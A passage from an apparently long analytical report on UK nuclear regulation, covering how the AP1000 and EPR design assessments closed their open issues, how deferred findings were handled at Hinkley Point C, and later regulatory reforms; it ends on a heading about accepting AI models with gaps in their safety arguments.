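The risk of a valve opening when it shouldn't was harder to dismiss. Westinghouse relied on control logic that requires separate signals to arm and fire a valve, and on a device that blocks false signals. It also concluded that if a valve did open at full reactor pressure, a pipe might bend and the movement might tear the cables from a neighbouring valve, but operators could still shut the plant down safely. ONR accepted this for the purposes of GDA.

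The American regulator observed some of ONR's meetings with Westinghouse about the squib valves and gave ONR its final report on the tests. The national regulators had also agreed a common position on them (Multinational Design Evaluation Programme, 2018).

ONR closed all seven actions but raised six Assessment Findings. The licensee would have to:

- develop the inspection and maintenance programme;
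- carry out qualification tests on the firing mechanism as built;
- monitor the conditions around the mechanisms throughout their life;
- specify the methods and equipment for electrical tests of the igniters;
- substantiate the reliability of the firing mechanism and its explosive components;
- arrange inspections and tests to detect ageing in the igniters.

Most of these depend on real hardware or on how an operator runs the plant. The fifth is more awkward because the reliability of the squib valves was central to the safety case, and part of the proof was still to come. Common failures of these valves contributed significantly to the estimated risk of core damage. ONR had settled that the valves were a reasonable choice and that the design could work, but it had not settled every part of the claim about how often they would fail.

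### The criticisms that Westinghouse lost

The safety case treats the sudden failure of some components, including the reactor vessel and the pressuriser (the tank that controls pressure in the main circuit), as so unlikely that the plant needs no protection against it. ONR therefore expected especially strong evidence that these components complied with the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' design code.

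The code allows two approaches. "Design by rule" uses simple formulae to find how thick the metal must be. "Design by analysis" calculates the stresses in detail, usually with a computer model, and compares them with permitted limits. Designers can combine the two, but may then leave a requirement unchecked by either. For example, two openings close together weaken a vessel more than the same openings far apart, and an engineer who applies the simple formulae to each opening separately may miss this.

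In 2011 a contractor checking a sample of the calculations for ONR found the reports hard to follow and raised many comments. The pressuriser report contained errors, even though Westinghouse's own engineers had already verified it. Westinghouse's replies came too late for Step 4, so ONR raised an issue with two actions. These were to finish reviewing the replies and to show that similar errors were not present elsewhere.

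This unfinished checking turned out to be a bigger problem than it had looked. When Westinghouse submitted its documents in 2015, the inspector found that most of the important comments from 2011 were still unresolved and that some of the new reports contained errors and inconsistencies. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *GDA Issue GI-AP1000-SI-05* (2017), it was no longer certain that the vessels met the code, and companies in China and the United States were already building AP1000s with them.

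Westinghouse told the American regulator, and ONR briefed both the American and Chinese regulators. Westinghouse convened a panel of experts, which agreed with ONR's conclusions. The company then assessed whether the errors amounted to a "substantial safety hazard", which American law would have required it to report, and decided that they did not.

ONR did not think that answered its question, because the American test let Westinghouse use best estimates and engineering judgement, and a vessel can pass it without being fully shown to meet the code. Westinghouse agreed to redo the calculations for all the vessels in the code's highest class. ONR widened its sample to include the steam generators and the passive cooling heat exchanger.

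The inspector noticed that the nozzles at the top of the pressuriser were so close together that their regions of high stress might overlap, which the code does not allow. Westinghouse agreed that they did overlap, but its calculation had used deliberately high loads from early in the design. When the engineers substituted the loads calculated for the finished pipework, the regions no longer overlapped and the design complied. In another case, Westinghouse's check on heat escaping from the pressuriser wrongly treated the heat as flowing inwards. The mistake made little difference to the result, but it weakened the company's argument that its checking was sound.

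The company also investigated why it had not dealt with the 2011 comments. It found that it had not properly tracked questions from outside organisations, and traced the failure to weaknesses in its safety culture, which it said it had since begun to correct. ONR wanted evidence and sent inspectors to Westinghouse's headquarters in the United States. They found the procedures clear, but saw the least evidence of real challenge in the vessels team's documents. Westinghouse then reviewed 92 documents from all its technical disciplines, with a NuGen engineer on the review team, and found the checking broadly consistent.

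The pause probably made this worse. The inspector wrote that sorting out the old comments had been extremely difficult, partly because so much time had passed and Westinghouse had revised many of the reports. But the pause did not cause the original failure. ONR had published the issue in 2011, along with the comments it was based on, and Westinghouse still needed its own system for tracking them.

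No one found an unsafe vessel, and ONR was satisfied that the ones it sampled complied with the code. It left five findings for the licensee. One, SI-13, concerned two-dimensional computer models that treat a vessel as the same all the way round. Real vessels have access holes and bolts, and Westinghouse had not shown that the simpler models always gave cautious results, though it was confident the margin would absorb any difference. The inspector recorded that the matter "could not be fully resolved within the GDA timescale".

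### How much did close-out change the reactor?

Closing the EPR's issues had led to 54 design changes. In its AP1000 summary, the Office for Nuclear Regulation reported that Westinghouse had proposed no new significant design enhancements (those in the top two grades) during the closure phase. It said the changes in the design reference mostly concerned matters such as materials, testing, code compliance and lessons from construction abroad.

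That statement is hard to reconcile with the condensate issue. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR's) own inspector found the new downspouts and gutters in a list, written during the closure phase, of changes that Westinghouse said met its highest criteria for safety significance. ONR may have meant that no important change was new by then, since Westinghouse had already developed the downspouts and gutters for its plants abroad. But they addressed a question that ONR had asked in 2011.

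In response to Fukushima, Westinghouse also proposed better flood protection for the most important batteries, improved connections for supplying power and water after the first 72 hours, and a stronger power supply for communications. ONR listed these modifications as resilience enhancements.

The contrast between 54 changes to the EPR and none to the AP1000 is therefore misleading. EDF and AREVA made their changes during the British assessment, so ONR counted them. Westinghouse did some of the equivalent work during the pause and submitted it as part of a revised standard design.

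### Resolved, or moved?

Closing the issues produced 112 new Assessment Findings for the AP1000, bringing the total to 708. The three issues described above account for 11 of the new findings, all from the valves and the vessels. Critics could reasonably ask whether ONR had resolved an issue if it closed it by writing several smaller ones for someone else to resolve.

By 2017 ONR had set out when an inspector should generally record a finding. At least one of these had to apply:

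- Resolving the matter requires information about the site.
- The solution depends on the licensee's design choices.
- The matter concerns features or choices specific to the operator.
- The licensee has to make decisions about its own organisation.
- The plant must first reach some stage of construction or commissioning.
- The matter needs more design detail than GDA can reasonably expect, for example from a manufacturer.

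ONR recorded 27 less important points as "minor shortfalls", which did not require specific action from the licensee. A point qualified only if it did not undermine ONR's confidence in the design or its understanding of the risks, and needed no modification or further proof.

These criteria are a fair way to judge individual cases. The test of the valve's firing mechanism as built clearly meets them, because it can't be done until the mechanism is built. So does the finding that the licensee should provide a system of checking that gives the most scrutiny to the most important components.

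SI-13 fits ONR's criteria less easily. It concerned Westinghouse's own calculation method, and did not obviously depend on a site, an operator or a finished component. Westinghouse had already recorded an action to do the missing work itself, but closure moved part of the issue to a later stage and a different company. The inspector's stated reason was lack of time, which is not on ONR's list. The last criterion could perhaps cover SI-13, but the word "reasonably" leaves so much to judgement that the criterion could cover a lot of unfinished work.

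The totals are inconclusive. The AP1000's 112 findings come to about two per issue, whereas the EPR's close-out produced nearly eight per issue. Westinghouse and ONR spent longer on the work, so they may have left less undone. But ONR had revised its process for findings after the EPR, and it may have classed as minor shortfalls some matters that it would once have called findings.

### Full acceptance and the end of Moorside

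On 24 March 2017, three days after the last closure, the chief nuclear inspector, Richard Savage, confirmed the decision to give full acceptance. His *Design Acceptance Confirmation for the AP1000® Reactor* (2017) replaced the interim acceptance with a full one, valid for ten years. The regulators announced it on 30 March. World Nuclear News' *AP1000 design completes UK regulatory assessment* (2017) reported that they were satisfied with the reactor "at this stage of the regulatory process". NuGen still needed permissions for the site, as the Environment Agency's *Regulators give design acceptance to the AP1000 power station design* (2017) noted, and ONR expected it to apply for a licence later that year.

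On 29 March, the day before the announcement, Westinghouse had filed for bankruptcy protection in the United States. It had lost billions of dollars on the four AP1000s under construction in Georgia and South Carolina. The owners of the South Carolina project abandoned it that July.

Toshiba, which had lost heavily on Westinghouse, no longer wanted to build nuclear power stations abroad. It tried to sell NuGen to the Korea Electric Power Corporation, which had its own reactor design, but the talks failed. In November 2018 Toshiba announced that it would wind NuGen up. NuGen had never applied for a site licence, so the 708 Assessment Findings had no licensee to resolve them.

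## What happened to the deferred matters at Hinkley Point C?

Unlike Moorside, Hinkley Point C had a licensee, NNB GenCo, to deal with the Assessment Findings. The company inherited 716 of them on the EPR, including work left over from closed GDA Issues. ONR first permitted construction of the nuclear island in November 2018, almost six years after full acceptance. By then the company had redesigned parts of the plant that closing the GDA Issues in 2012 was supposed to have settled.

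### Did the bar on construction hold?

When ONR granted the site licence on 26 November 2012, up to 13 of the 31 GDA Issues were still open, judging by the 18 closures it had announced before December. Fewer may have been open, because ONR sometimes announced closures in batches. ONR did not close the issue on the safety report and other documents until 7 December, so at least that one was open.

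For the next four years, work on the site was mainly moving earth, removing old asbestos, and building temporary roads and offices, according to ONR (2017). NNB GenCo was waiting for a decision to fund the project. EDF's board approved the investment in July 2016, and the British government, EDF and its partner China General Nuclear signed the final agreements that September, as Nuclear Engineering International reported.

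ONR made the bar on construction legally binding in October 2016. Under a condition of the site licence, NNB GenCo had to get ONR's consent before pouring the first concrete for any structure important to nuclear safety, and again before pouring concrete for the nuclear island. In the 2011 interim acceptance, ONR had only stated its "current intent" to withhold consent.

| Date | What ONR permitted |
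|---|---|
| March 2017 | First nuclear safety concrete, for underground galleries that carry pipes and cables |
| July 2018 | The pumping station |
| November 2018 | Nuclear island concrete for the first reactor |
| December 2024 | Installation of the first reactor vessel |

The March 2017 consent did not cover every part of the construction, according to an ONR director quoted in NucNet's *UK regulator gives first consent for start of Hinkley Point C construction*. ONR announced its consent for the nuclear island 20 months later, on 23 November 2018 (World Nuclear News' *Consent granted for Hinkley nuclear island concrete*). The first concrete was for the "common raft", a cross-shaped slab about four metres thick that supports the reactor building, the fuel building and the four safeguard buildings.

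So the condition held, but the project never tested it. ONR had closed every GDA Issue more than three years before EDF decided to invest, and NNB GenCo never had builders standing idle because of an open issue. We therefore can't tell from Hinkley Point C whether ONR would have enforced the condition against a company that was ready to pour concrete.

### How NNB GenCo and ONR tracked the findings

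ONR counted 716 findings, slightly fewer than Bateman's 724. NNB GenCo wrote resolution plans for them, as the designers had done for the GDA Issues. When it thought it had finished work on a finding, it sent ONR a full closure form that summarised the reasons for closing the finding and linked to the evidence. It used an interim form to record partial progress, either because it had planned to close the finding in stages or because it wanted to pass a milestone before finishing. ONR's specialist inspectors then decided whether they agreed.

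Work on the deferred matters started slowly. In *First Project Convergence Point at Hinkley Point C* (2014), a progress report from two years after the licence, ONR called the slow closure of findings one of the biggest regulatory risks to the project. It wanted urgent progress in areas including civil engineering, electrical systems, and control and instrumentation. Its inspectors had seen little new safety case material since 2012, which ONR attributed to the wait for investment.

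ONR later reported how many findings it had wanted closed by each of three milestones.

| Milestone | Findings due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear safety concrete, 2017 | 42 | All closed or covered by an adequate interim form |
| Nuclear island concrete, 2018 | 118 | Most closed, a small number unfinished or moved to a later date |
| First reactor vessel, 2024 | 64 | 49 closed, 15 moved to a later date |

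NNB GenCo also put forward 82 findings at the first milestone and 190 at the second, hoping to close them early or show progress.

ONR was more lenient with findings than with GDA Issues, because "adequate progress" on a finding could be enough for work to proceed. In a few cases in 2018, ONR's inspectors rejected the company's case for closing a finding, or were still asking for clarification, but agreed that the company could start pouring concrete. ONR (2018) explained that the company could supply the remaining evidence afterwards.

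Even if no finding appears twice, the three lists cover only 224 of the 716 findings. The consent reports do not give a total of open findings, so an outsider cannot tell from them how much of the 2012 backlog remains. Many findings concern the commissioning or operation of the plant, which is not yet finished, so some may be open only because they are not yet due.

New open items also appeared. NNB GenCo let the first reactor vessel leave its French factory in November 2022 with 20 "open points" to resolve later. Six were unfinished when ONR consented to the vessel's installation. The inspectors accepted this because the remaining work would mostly provide extra confirmation of the vessel's strength, and the company would complete it before hot testing of the plant. ONR's *LC 19(4) Consent* (2025) notes that moving the vessel into place would not normally have needed formal consent, since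 the main risks were to workers and equipment. ONR required consent partly because questions remained about manufacturing records, and partly so that it would publish its reasons for trusting such an important component.

NNB GenCo ran its own checks before each of these steps. For the nuclear island, it set itself 57 expectations, and an internal panel found that it had met all but five. The company moved those five into an action plan and reported that it had completed them before ONR gave consent. Its internal regulator and nuclear safety committee also reviewed the evidence.

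### Why 17 hold points did not fit

At the end of the EPR's assessment, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assigned the findings to 17 points in the construction of a plant, such as the installation of the reactor vessel. The licensee was supposed to close each finding by its assigned point. But NNB GenCo, the licensee for Hinkley Point C, organised its schedule around four hold points. ONR later described the mismatch as unhelpful.

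The reactor vessel shows one way such a scheme can go wrong. Most of the 64 findings due at its installation concerned structural integrity. In 2012 ONR thought this was the right deadline for them, but the company later scheduled the work on 15 of them for after the installation. ONR could have insisted on the original deadline even though it no longer matched the work, but it agreed to move it.

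After a workshop with the industry, ONR stopped setting deadlines for findings. The licensee now proposes a date for each one and discusses it with ONR when they agree the construction schedule. ONR had adopted this approach by the time it finished assessing the AP1000 in 2017.

The change makes sense because a regulator reviewing a generic design can't know the order in which a future company will build it. But a company with a schedule to protect now sets the deadline. Under the old system, ONR published a deadline before anyone had a commercial reason to dispute it, and had to agree openly to any delay. ONR can still refuse consent at a major milestone if it thinks the company has left too much undone.

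### Closed issues that needed more work

Some of the hardest work after 2012 concerned GDA Issues that ONR had already closed.

One of these was the issue about leaks from the spent fuel pool. EDF and AREVA had agreed to seal the rooms around the fuel transfer tube, but within about a year NNB GenCo considered this impracticable because the designer had told it that sealed rooms would be very difficult to build. It proposed instead to show that the tube was a "high integrity component", made and inspected to such a standard that the safety case need not allow for its failure. ONR had criticised a similar argument when it raised the issue. In ONR's *Hinkley Point C Pre-Construction Safety Report 2012* (2014), the inspector asked the company to prove that the new approach reduced risks as low as reasonably practicable.

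In 2018 NNB GenCo submitted a new design that returned to the principle agreed in 2012. It added a second barrier against leaks if the tube or the other openings failed completely. ONR's inspectors supported the change that November, although the company's evidence for it was incomplete.

The issue about essential support systems followed a similar course. ONR closed it in 2012 after agreeing outline changes to the ventilation and cooling, but in 2014 it still listed backup ventilation for the safeguard buildings as an unresolved design risk. NNB GenCo set up a task force in 2015, added backup ventilation that used different equipment, and redesigned parts of the buildings. Changes to the ventilation and the electronics affected each other. The company doubled the number of cabinets for the protection system's electronics from 18 to 36, which gave the ventilation more heat to remove. It also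 raised the ventilation to the highest safety class, which meant adding a separate control system of the same class.

In a later review of its influence on the design, ONR (2024) wrote that NNB GenCo had "ultimately addressed" this shortfall after GDA. That is hard to reconcile with ONR's decision to close the issue during GDA. In 2012 the regulator had a credible direction for the design, and the licensee then spent years finding out what it involved.

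The wait for investment probably helped. NNB GenCo was not ready to ask ONR to accept the new ventilation design until 2018, when it also wanted to start building the nuclear island. If EDF had approved the project in 2013, ONR might have had to choose between delaying construction and letting the builders pour concrete before the company knew how large the ventilation had to be. ONR could not have used the GDA condition, because it had already closed the issue, so it would have had to rely on its powers under the site licence.

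The design was still unfinished in 2018. ONR's inspectors acknowledged that fixing the shape of the raft might rule out some later improvements, and that some assumptions behind the structural design would be confirmed only after construction, but they judged the risk small enough to accept.

NNB GenCo settled one question left over from GDA after the first concrete pour. The EPR's designers had planned to wrap the main reactor components in fibrous insulation. ONR worried that a burst pipe could tear fibres loose and that these could clog the filters through which cooling water returns to the core. EDF and AREVA did not show during GDA that their choice reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable. NNB GenCo later replaced nearly all the fibre in the containment building, mostly with metal insulation, and submitted the formal change in 2020. The metal took up more room, so the company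 had to alter the layout of equipment, change the filters and test the pumps again. It described this work as a recovery project lasting several years.

### The backup system and the smart devices

The EPR's non-computerised backup was still an outline when ONR closed the issue in 2012. By October 2024 NNB GenCo was putting it into the plant. ONR reported that the backup had taken a great deal of work to design, develop, test and approve, and that it needed extra space and cooling. The overall arrangement of the control systems had changed little since 2012.

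The backup now also serves as protection against cyber-attacks, a purpose that received little attention during GDA. It does not run on software, so it should still work if an attack disables the computer-based systems. ONR considers this a compelling reason to have the backup, even without the original reason.

ONR was less careful when it wrote in 2024 that using different technologies gives assurance that common cause failures "are eliminated from the design". That assurance depends partly on whether the backup shares sensors with one of the computer-based systems, which ONR had left for the licensee to settle before pouring the nuclear island concrete. ONR's inspectors were satisfied in 2018 with the findings due by then, but the consent report discusses these findings only as a group and does not explain what the licensee decided about the sensors.

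We know much less about the "smart devices". The designers had not finished either trial of their method for approving them. ONR's 2024 review does not cover these devices, because it was limited to the changes that NNB GenCo considered most expensive. The consent reports give totals for findings but no separate account of the one on smart devices. So it is unclear whether the method worked as well as ONR expected when it closed the issue.

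### The argument over 7,000 changes

In January 2024 NNB GenCo announced that Hinkley Point C would cost more and take longer. The company said in its newsletter that it had "substantially adapted" the design to meet British regulations, with 7,000 changes, 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. Journalists increasingly blamed ONR alone, although the company had not. Some of the changes came from requirements that the Environment Agency or the Health and Safety Executive enforces.

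ONR asked NNB GenCo which regulatory changes had affected cost and schedule the most, and reviewed those. It could not identify the 7,000 changes individually. It thought that about 5,000 dated from the basic design work of 2014 to 2018, for which no breakdown exists, and the other 2,000 from the detailed design in 2019. NNB GenCo had rated only 7% of the changes in the detailed phase as significant, which would be about 140. That category included expensive changes unrelated to nuclear safety.

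The figure of 7,000 is therefore a poor measure of what regulation required. ONR's figure of 82 changes during GDA cannot fairly be compared with it either, because a single change agreed in 2012 could lead to many smaller ones once engineers worked out the details.

NNB GenCo told ONR that its main civil works contract, which excludes the marine works, used about 21% more concrete than the company had estimated in 2010. ONR estimated that the building changes agreed during GDA added less than 5% to the concrete and steel in that contract. If the two percentages are comparable, those changes explain less than a quarter of the extra concrete. ONR attributed much of the rest to local ground conditions, additional buildings and lessons from other EPRs. But the amount of concrete is a poor measure of the cost of redesign. ONR accepted that adding a floor to two safeguard buildings took considerable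 effort even though it used little concrete.

ONR concluded that the changes it reviewed were proportionate and broadly consistent with what other regulators required. It also found that the designers had identified the changes early and that these had "remained largely unchanged since 2012".

The comparison with other countries is fairly persuasive. Finland's EPR already had a hardwired backup when ONR asked for one. French regulators shared the concern about the control systems, although they accepted a different solution at Flamanville, where the design was further advanced. EDF has also chosen metal insulation for the EPR2, the successor it plans to build in France.

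The finding that the changes stayed largely the same is weaker. The designers knew about the problems by 2012, but NNB GenCo later replaced the solution for the transfer tube, reworked the ventilation and abandoned most of the fibrous insulation. ONR's questions stayed the same, but a company planning its budget in 2012 needed the answers, and some of those changed.

ONR also had limited evidence that the changes were proportionate. Judging this requires comparing cost with safety benefit, and ONR had no specific figures for the cost of the new insulation. It pointed out that neither the designers nor NNB GenCo had ever argued that a change was grossly disproportionate. This is relevant evidence, but a company that wants approval quickly may prefer to accept a change than dispute it. ONR accepted that the changes had taken more effort than EDF and AREVA estimated when they proposed them.

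ONR's staff wrote, checked and approved the review, and ONR had an interest in the result. Letting NNB GenCo choose the changes reduced the risk that ONR would pick only those easy to defend. NNB GenCo also had an interest, because it was explaining an overrun. An independent reviewer would need access to the project's accounts to settle the dispute.

### What the assessment did to the cost and schedule

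Under the agreement of October 2015, the project was to cost £18 billion and the first reactor was to start in 2025 or 2026. NNB GenCo has since raised its cost estimate and moved the dates back, including in the January 2024 announcement. Both reactors were still under construction at the end of May 2025, according to the energy department's latest report on nuclear safety, *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* (DESNZ, 2026).

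We can attribute some features of the plant to the assessment, including the non-computerised backup, the barriers around the fuel route and part of the extra ventilation. These took engineering time and money. The assessment does not explain why construction started so late, because the design had full acceptance more than three years before EDF agreed to pay for the project.

Closing issues on outline designs may also have made the project look cheaper and more settled in 2012 than it was. The ventilation is the best example, since the company was still redesigning it years after ONR had closed the issue. But neither NNB GenCo's newsletter nor ONR's review gives the cost of any individual regulatory change, so we cannot calculate how much of the overrun came from the assessment.

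## Did the regulators go on using interim acceptance?

Both regulators have kept interim acceptance in their guidance, but they have not given it to any design since December 2011. The next two reactors they assessed, the UK ABWR and the UK HPR1000, received full acceptance without an interim stage. Several developers of small reactors have since asked for a shorter assessment, which ends with a statement of the regulators' views instead of an acceptance.

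### The rule today

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's current *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) lets ONR give interim acceptance at the end of the last step if it is "largely satisfied with the design and generic safety and security cases". The wording is close to that of 2010, and ONR still requires a credible resolution plan for each GDA Issue. The Environment Agency's *New nuclear power plants* sets the same condition for the agency's own interim statement. A design with GDA Issues and no credible plans gets neither interim nor full acceptance.

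ONR now expects to need interim acceptance less often. In 2011 it said it had always envisaged that some issues would remain at the end of the assessment. It now expects that a separate period for resolving GDA Issues will "only be necessary by exception".

The guidance also reflects the AP1000's long pause. ONR expects the work on GDA Issues to follow closely after interim acceptance, and warns that the design and the standards will change during a long gap, which can complicate and extend the work. A company that wants to resolve its issues within GDA now needs ONR's agreement to continue. But ONR still sets no deadline, so a company could leave its issues open for years, as Westinghouse did.

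The restriction on construction looks slightly wider than before. The 2011 letters referred to safety-related construction of the nuclear island, but ONR now requires a GDA Issue to be resolved before it will consider permitting any "nuclear safety related construction". Read literally, the new wording would have covered the underground galleries at Hinkley Point C.

### The designs that followed

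Hitachi-GE, a Japanese-American venture, submitted the UK ABWR, a boiling water reactor. The Chinese company CGN and EDF submitted the UK HPR1000, a pressurised water reactor. The Environment Agency's *Statement of findings on initial assessment of General Nuclear System's UK HPR1000* shows that interim acceptance was a possible result for the HPR1000. The regulators did not need to use it.

The dates for the small reactors in the table come mainly from the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *International Collaboration on New Reactor Designs* (2026).

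| Design | Dates | Position in early December 2026 | GDA Issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK ABWR | 2013 to 2017 | Full acceptance | None |
| UK HPR1000 | 2017 to 2022 | Full acceptance | None |
| Rolls-Royce SMR | From April 2022 | In Step 3, the last step | Not yet decided |
| BWRX-300 | Requested January 2024, ended December 2025 | Step 2 statement | Not used at this stage |
| SMR-300 | Requested June 2023, ended March 2026 | Step 2 statement | Not used at this stage |

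ONR's guidance does not record how many Assessment Findings the ABWR and the HPR1000 left for a future licensee. Nobody has started building either reactor in Britain, so no licensee has had to work through them.

The Rolls-Royce SMR, a 470-megawatt pressurised water reactor, is the next design that could receive interim acceptance, though the company is seeking full acceptance. When Step 2 ended in July 2024, the Office for Nuclear Regulation expected the whole assessment to take 57 months and finish in December 2026. The regulators had not announced a decision by the start of that month.

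Other designs are at earlier stages or have dropped out. The government asked for an assessment of newcleo's lead-cooled reactor in June 2025, but the company decided the next month to wind down its British programme. TerraPower's sodium-cooled Natrium reactor got a favourable decision on entry in February 2026. In September 2026 the government directed the regulators to begin assessing X-energy's gas-cooled Xe-100, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026). On 3 December ministers endorsed a plan for up to 12 of these reactors at Hartlepool, as the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Next generation nuclear project endorsed* (2026) reports.

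### Dealing with gaps during the review

Many of the GDA Issues of 2011 arose because information came late or the companies did not understand what a British safety case required. The regulators have since tried to address both problems earlier. In *New GDA guidance for requesting parties* (2019), the Office for Nuclear Regulation announced a revised process that drew on lessons from the earlier assessments.

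Step 1 now takes about a year and includes a gap analysis, in which the company compares its documents with British expectations and proposes how to fill the gaps. Before each later step, the company must assess its readiness, and ONR then does its own review. The next step begins only when every technical topic is ready. ONR can postpone the step if the documents are not available, and it stops the assessment if the company will not accept the delay.

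The regulators also handle concerns that arise during the assessment much as they handle GDA Issues. The company must produce a resolution plan for every Regulatory Observation and Regulatory Issue. ONR publishes such plans, and the letters that close the concerns, while the assessment is under way.

One of these concerns resembles the EPR's problem with its spent fuel pool. The Office for Nuclear Regulation found that Rolls-Royce SMR's early analysis dealt mainly with faults in the reactor at power and was less developed for the pool and the rest of the fuel's route through the plant. It asked the company to present a full safety demonstration for that route during GDA. For the EPR, the equivalent work became a GDA Issue after the planned assessment had ended.

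Another observation took nearly 14 months to close. In June 2025 ONR asked Rolls-Royce SMR to show that its designers were considering ordinary workplace hazards. The closure letter, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Closure of Regulatory Observation RO-RRSMR-011* (2026), confirms that the company submitted what it had promised and that the answer was adequate. If ONR had raised the same question in the last year of the review, it might have had to extend the assessment or list the question as unresolved.

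Working this way ought to shorten any list at the end. It also gives the regulators more leverage, because the company is still waiting for a result. But the record doesn't prove that the reforms made interim acceptance unnecessary. The ABWR assessment finished two years before the 2019 guidance came out, so the new three-step process can't explain its result. Later companies could read about what had gone wrong with the EPR and the AP1000, and the regulators had more experience. ONR may also have classed some matters as findings that it would have called GDA Issues in 2011, since its criteria for findings leave room for judgement.

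### A statement in place of an acceptance

The reforms also gave companies another way to stop early. They can now ask for a two-step assessment, which leaves out the detailed review of evidence and ends with a "GDA statement". In Step 2 the regulators examine the claims and arguments and check that the company has plans to gather the evidence. ONR then says whether the design is potentially capable of being built and operated safely, and lists the gaps and how significant they are.

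The statement issued after a two-step assessment is much weaker than interim acceptance. When ONR granted interim acceptance in 2011, it had sampled the detailed evidence and was confident in the design apart from the listed issues. After only two steps, most of the evidence is still to come, so the list of gaps cannot be complete. A company has to go through Step 3 to get full acceptance, even if it closes every gap on the list.

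ONR refuses to assess some proposals. For example, it would not review a control system by itself, because it could not judge the system without knowing what it must do for the rest of the plant. It might assess one module of a multi-reactor plant, but would not give full acceptance without considering how the modules affect each other.

GE Vernova Hitachi's BWRX-300 was the first design to complete the two-step process, according to the Environment Agency's *World first as GE Vernova completes Step 2 generic design assessment* (2025). Great British Energy – Nuclear, the state-owned company developing new stations, did not choose it for its first small reactor project, which left ONR with no live British project to support. There is nobody in Britain to close the gaps in the BWRX-300's case, as with the AP1000's findings.

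Holtec's SMR-300 followed in March 2026. Atherton (2026) announced this for the Environment Agency in *Holtec small modular reactor completes nuclear regulators design assessment*. Holtec and EDF want to build the reactor at Cottam in Nottinghamshire, and ONR expected its next discussions with them to be about a site licence rather than Step 3. Last Energy, which plans four very small reactors in South Wales, is skipping GDA. ONR will assess its design while considering the licence application.

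The regulators have adapted their rules to these choices. *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations*, from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), says that the confidence ONR needs in a design before granting a site licence broadly matches a Step 2 assessment. A company can therefore hold a licence while much of the evidence is missing, but ONR needs information equivalent to Step 3 before safety-related construction can start.

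This is close to what interim acceptance did, but stronger, because a hold point under a site licence is legally binding. However, it gives the public less information, because the regulators do not have to publish the kind of complete list they published for the EPR and the AP1000, which named each gap and included a plan for resolving it.

### What happens after ten years

The EPR's full acceptance lasted ten years from 13 December 2012, so it expired in December 2022. The history of past assessments in ONR's 2024 guidance records no renewal. The expiry hardly mattered for Hinkley Point C, because ONR had permitted the nuclear island four years earlier and was regulating the project through its licence. It also did not stop the next EPR station, Sizewell C in Suffolk, which was under construction in October 2025.

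The AP1000's acceptance expires in March 2027. To renew it, Westinghouse would have to review the safety case as operators of existing plants do every ten years. ONR expects this to take less work than the original assessment, but it could ask for design improvements that have become reasonably practicable since then. ONR's February 2026 update on new reactors doesn't mention renewing the AP1000's acceptance, but it does discuss the AP300, a smaller reactor that Westinghouse says is based on the AP1000. If an AP300 assessment begins, ONR expects to reuse some of its earlier work.

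A company could still apply for a licence to build an AP1000 after the acceptance expires, but ONR undertakes to take an acceptance into account only while it is valid. The time limit is reasonable because, outside the 51 GDA Issues, the 2017 acceptance rested largely on conclusions from 2011, some of which will be more than 15 years old by March 2027.

### The pressure for faster decisions

In 2025 the Prime Minister asked the economist John Fingleton to lead a review of nuclear regulation. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) concluded that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. He blamed regulators, government and industry, and the causes he identified included overlapping regulators, excessive caution and weak incentives to control costs. One of his 47 recommendations was that regulators should decide within two years whether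 a design is acceptable and license it within another year.

The industry agreed with the diagnosis. Tom Greatrex, chief executive of the Nuclear Industry Association, complained in *NIA response to Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce final report* that "costly and bureaucratic processes" had too often stood in the way of energy security and action on climate change.

Fingleton's example from GDA is the EPR's non-computerised backup system. He reports that it took over a decade to design, needed 76 more equipment cabinets in each of Hinkley Point C's two units and, together with the larger buildings, added hundreds of millions of pounds to the cost. The earlier dispute over the 7,000 design changes lacked a figure of this kind. However, the review does not cite the evidence behind its case studies, and because this one does not estimate how much the backup reduced the risk, it does not show that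 the expense was disproportionate.

In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle and promised to implement them by the end of 2027, subject to parliamentary time. Parliament would give ONR a duty to further the government's goals on growth, climate and national security. A new Nuclear Commission would settle matters that regulators could not agree on. The government also planned to define "grossly disproportionate" in law, which could change how much a designer has to do before ONR considers a gap closed. ONR welcomed the response.

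None of this abolishes interim acceptance, but the two-year target could make it more attractive. ONR's 2024 guidance allows three years for Steps 2 and 3 together, and ONR expected them to take 45 months for the Rolls-Royce SMR. The regulators plan to save time by leaving Step 1 out of the two years and by insisting on a stable design and a full set of documents at the start. If significant questions still remained after two years, they would have to overrun, refuse the design or accept it with a list of open items, which is much the same choice as they faced in 2011.

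### What a faster review could miss

Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, in *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), point out that risks that would stop a licence application today may seem acceptable in future. They think it important that regulators stay appropriately cautious as they try to be efficient. They also doubt that safety cases can become much simpler, because ONR will still need enough technical detail to judge how a company is managing the risks. As of August 2026, they saw no "radical reset" in what ONR had done, but the largest changes were still to come.

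The government answers that it wants "smarter regulation", not deregulation, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has said its standards will stay the same. In ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), Colin Tait, a deputy director, said the aim was to return safety cases to their original purpose as a practical tool for managing risk. A safety case can be made shorter without adding gaps.

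Fingleton wanted a strong presumption that British regulators would concentrate on risks specific to the country or site when a trusted foreign regulator had already approved a design. In May 2026, the regulators adopted a policy on using other countries' judgements. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment* (2026) presents the policy as a way to avoid duplication without lowering standards.

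The AP1000 provides evidence for both sides. Under Fingleton's presumption, British inspectors would have had less reason to question the return of water to the cooling tank or the calculations for the pressure vessels. But American calculations later helped ONR close the question about the water. Sharing work saved time after someone had found the problem, which is different from assuming that another regulator has already found it.

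The regulators plan to replace the current guidance by spring 2027 with a single framework covering the period up to the start of construction. They intend to issue one joint decision on whether a design is acceptable, in place of ONR's confirmation and the Environment Agency's statement. They do not say in their announcement whether that decision will have an interim form.

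## How are AI models accepted today when the safety argument has gaps?

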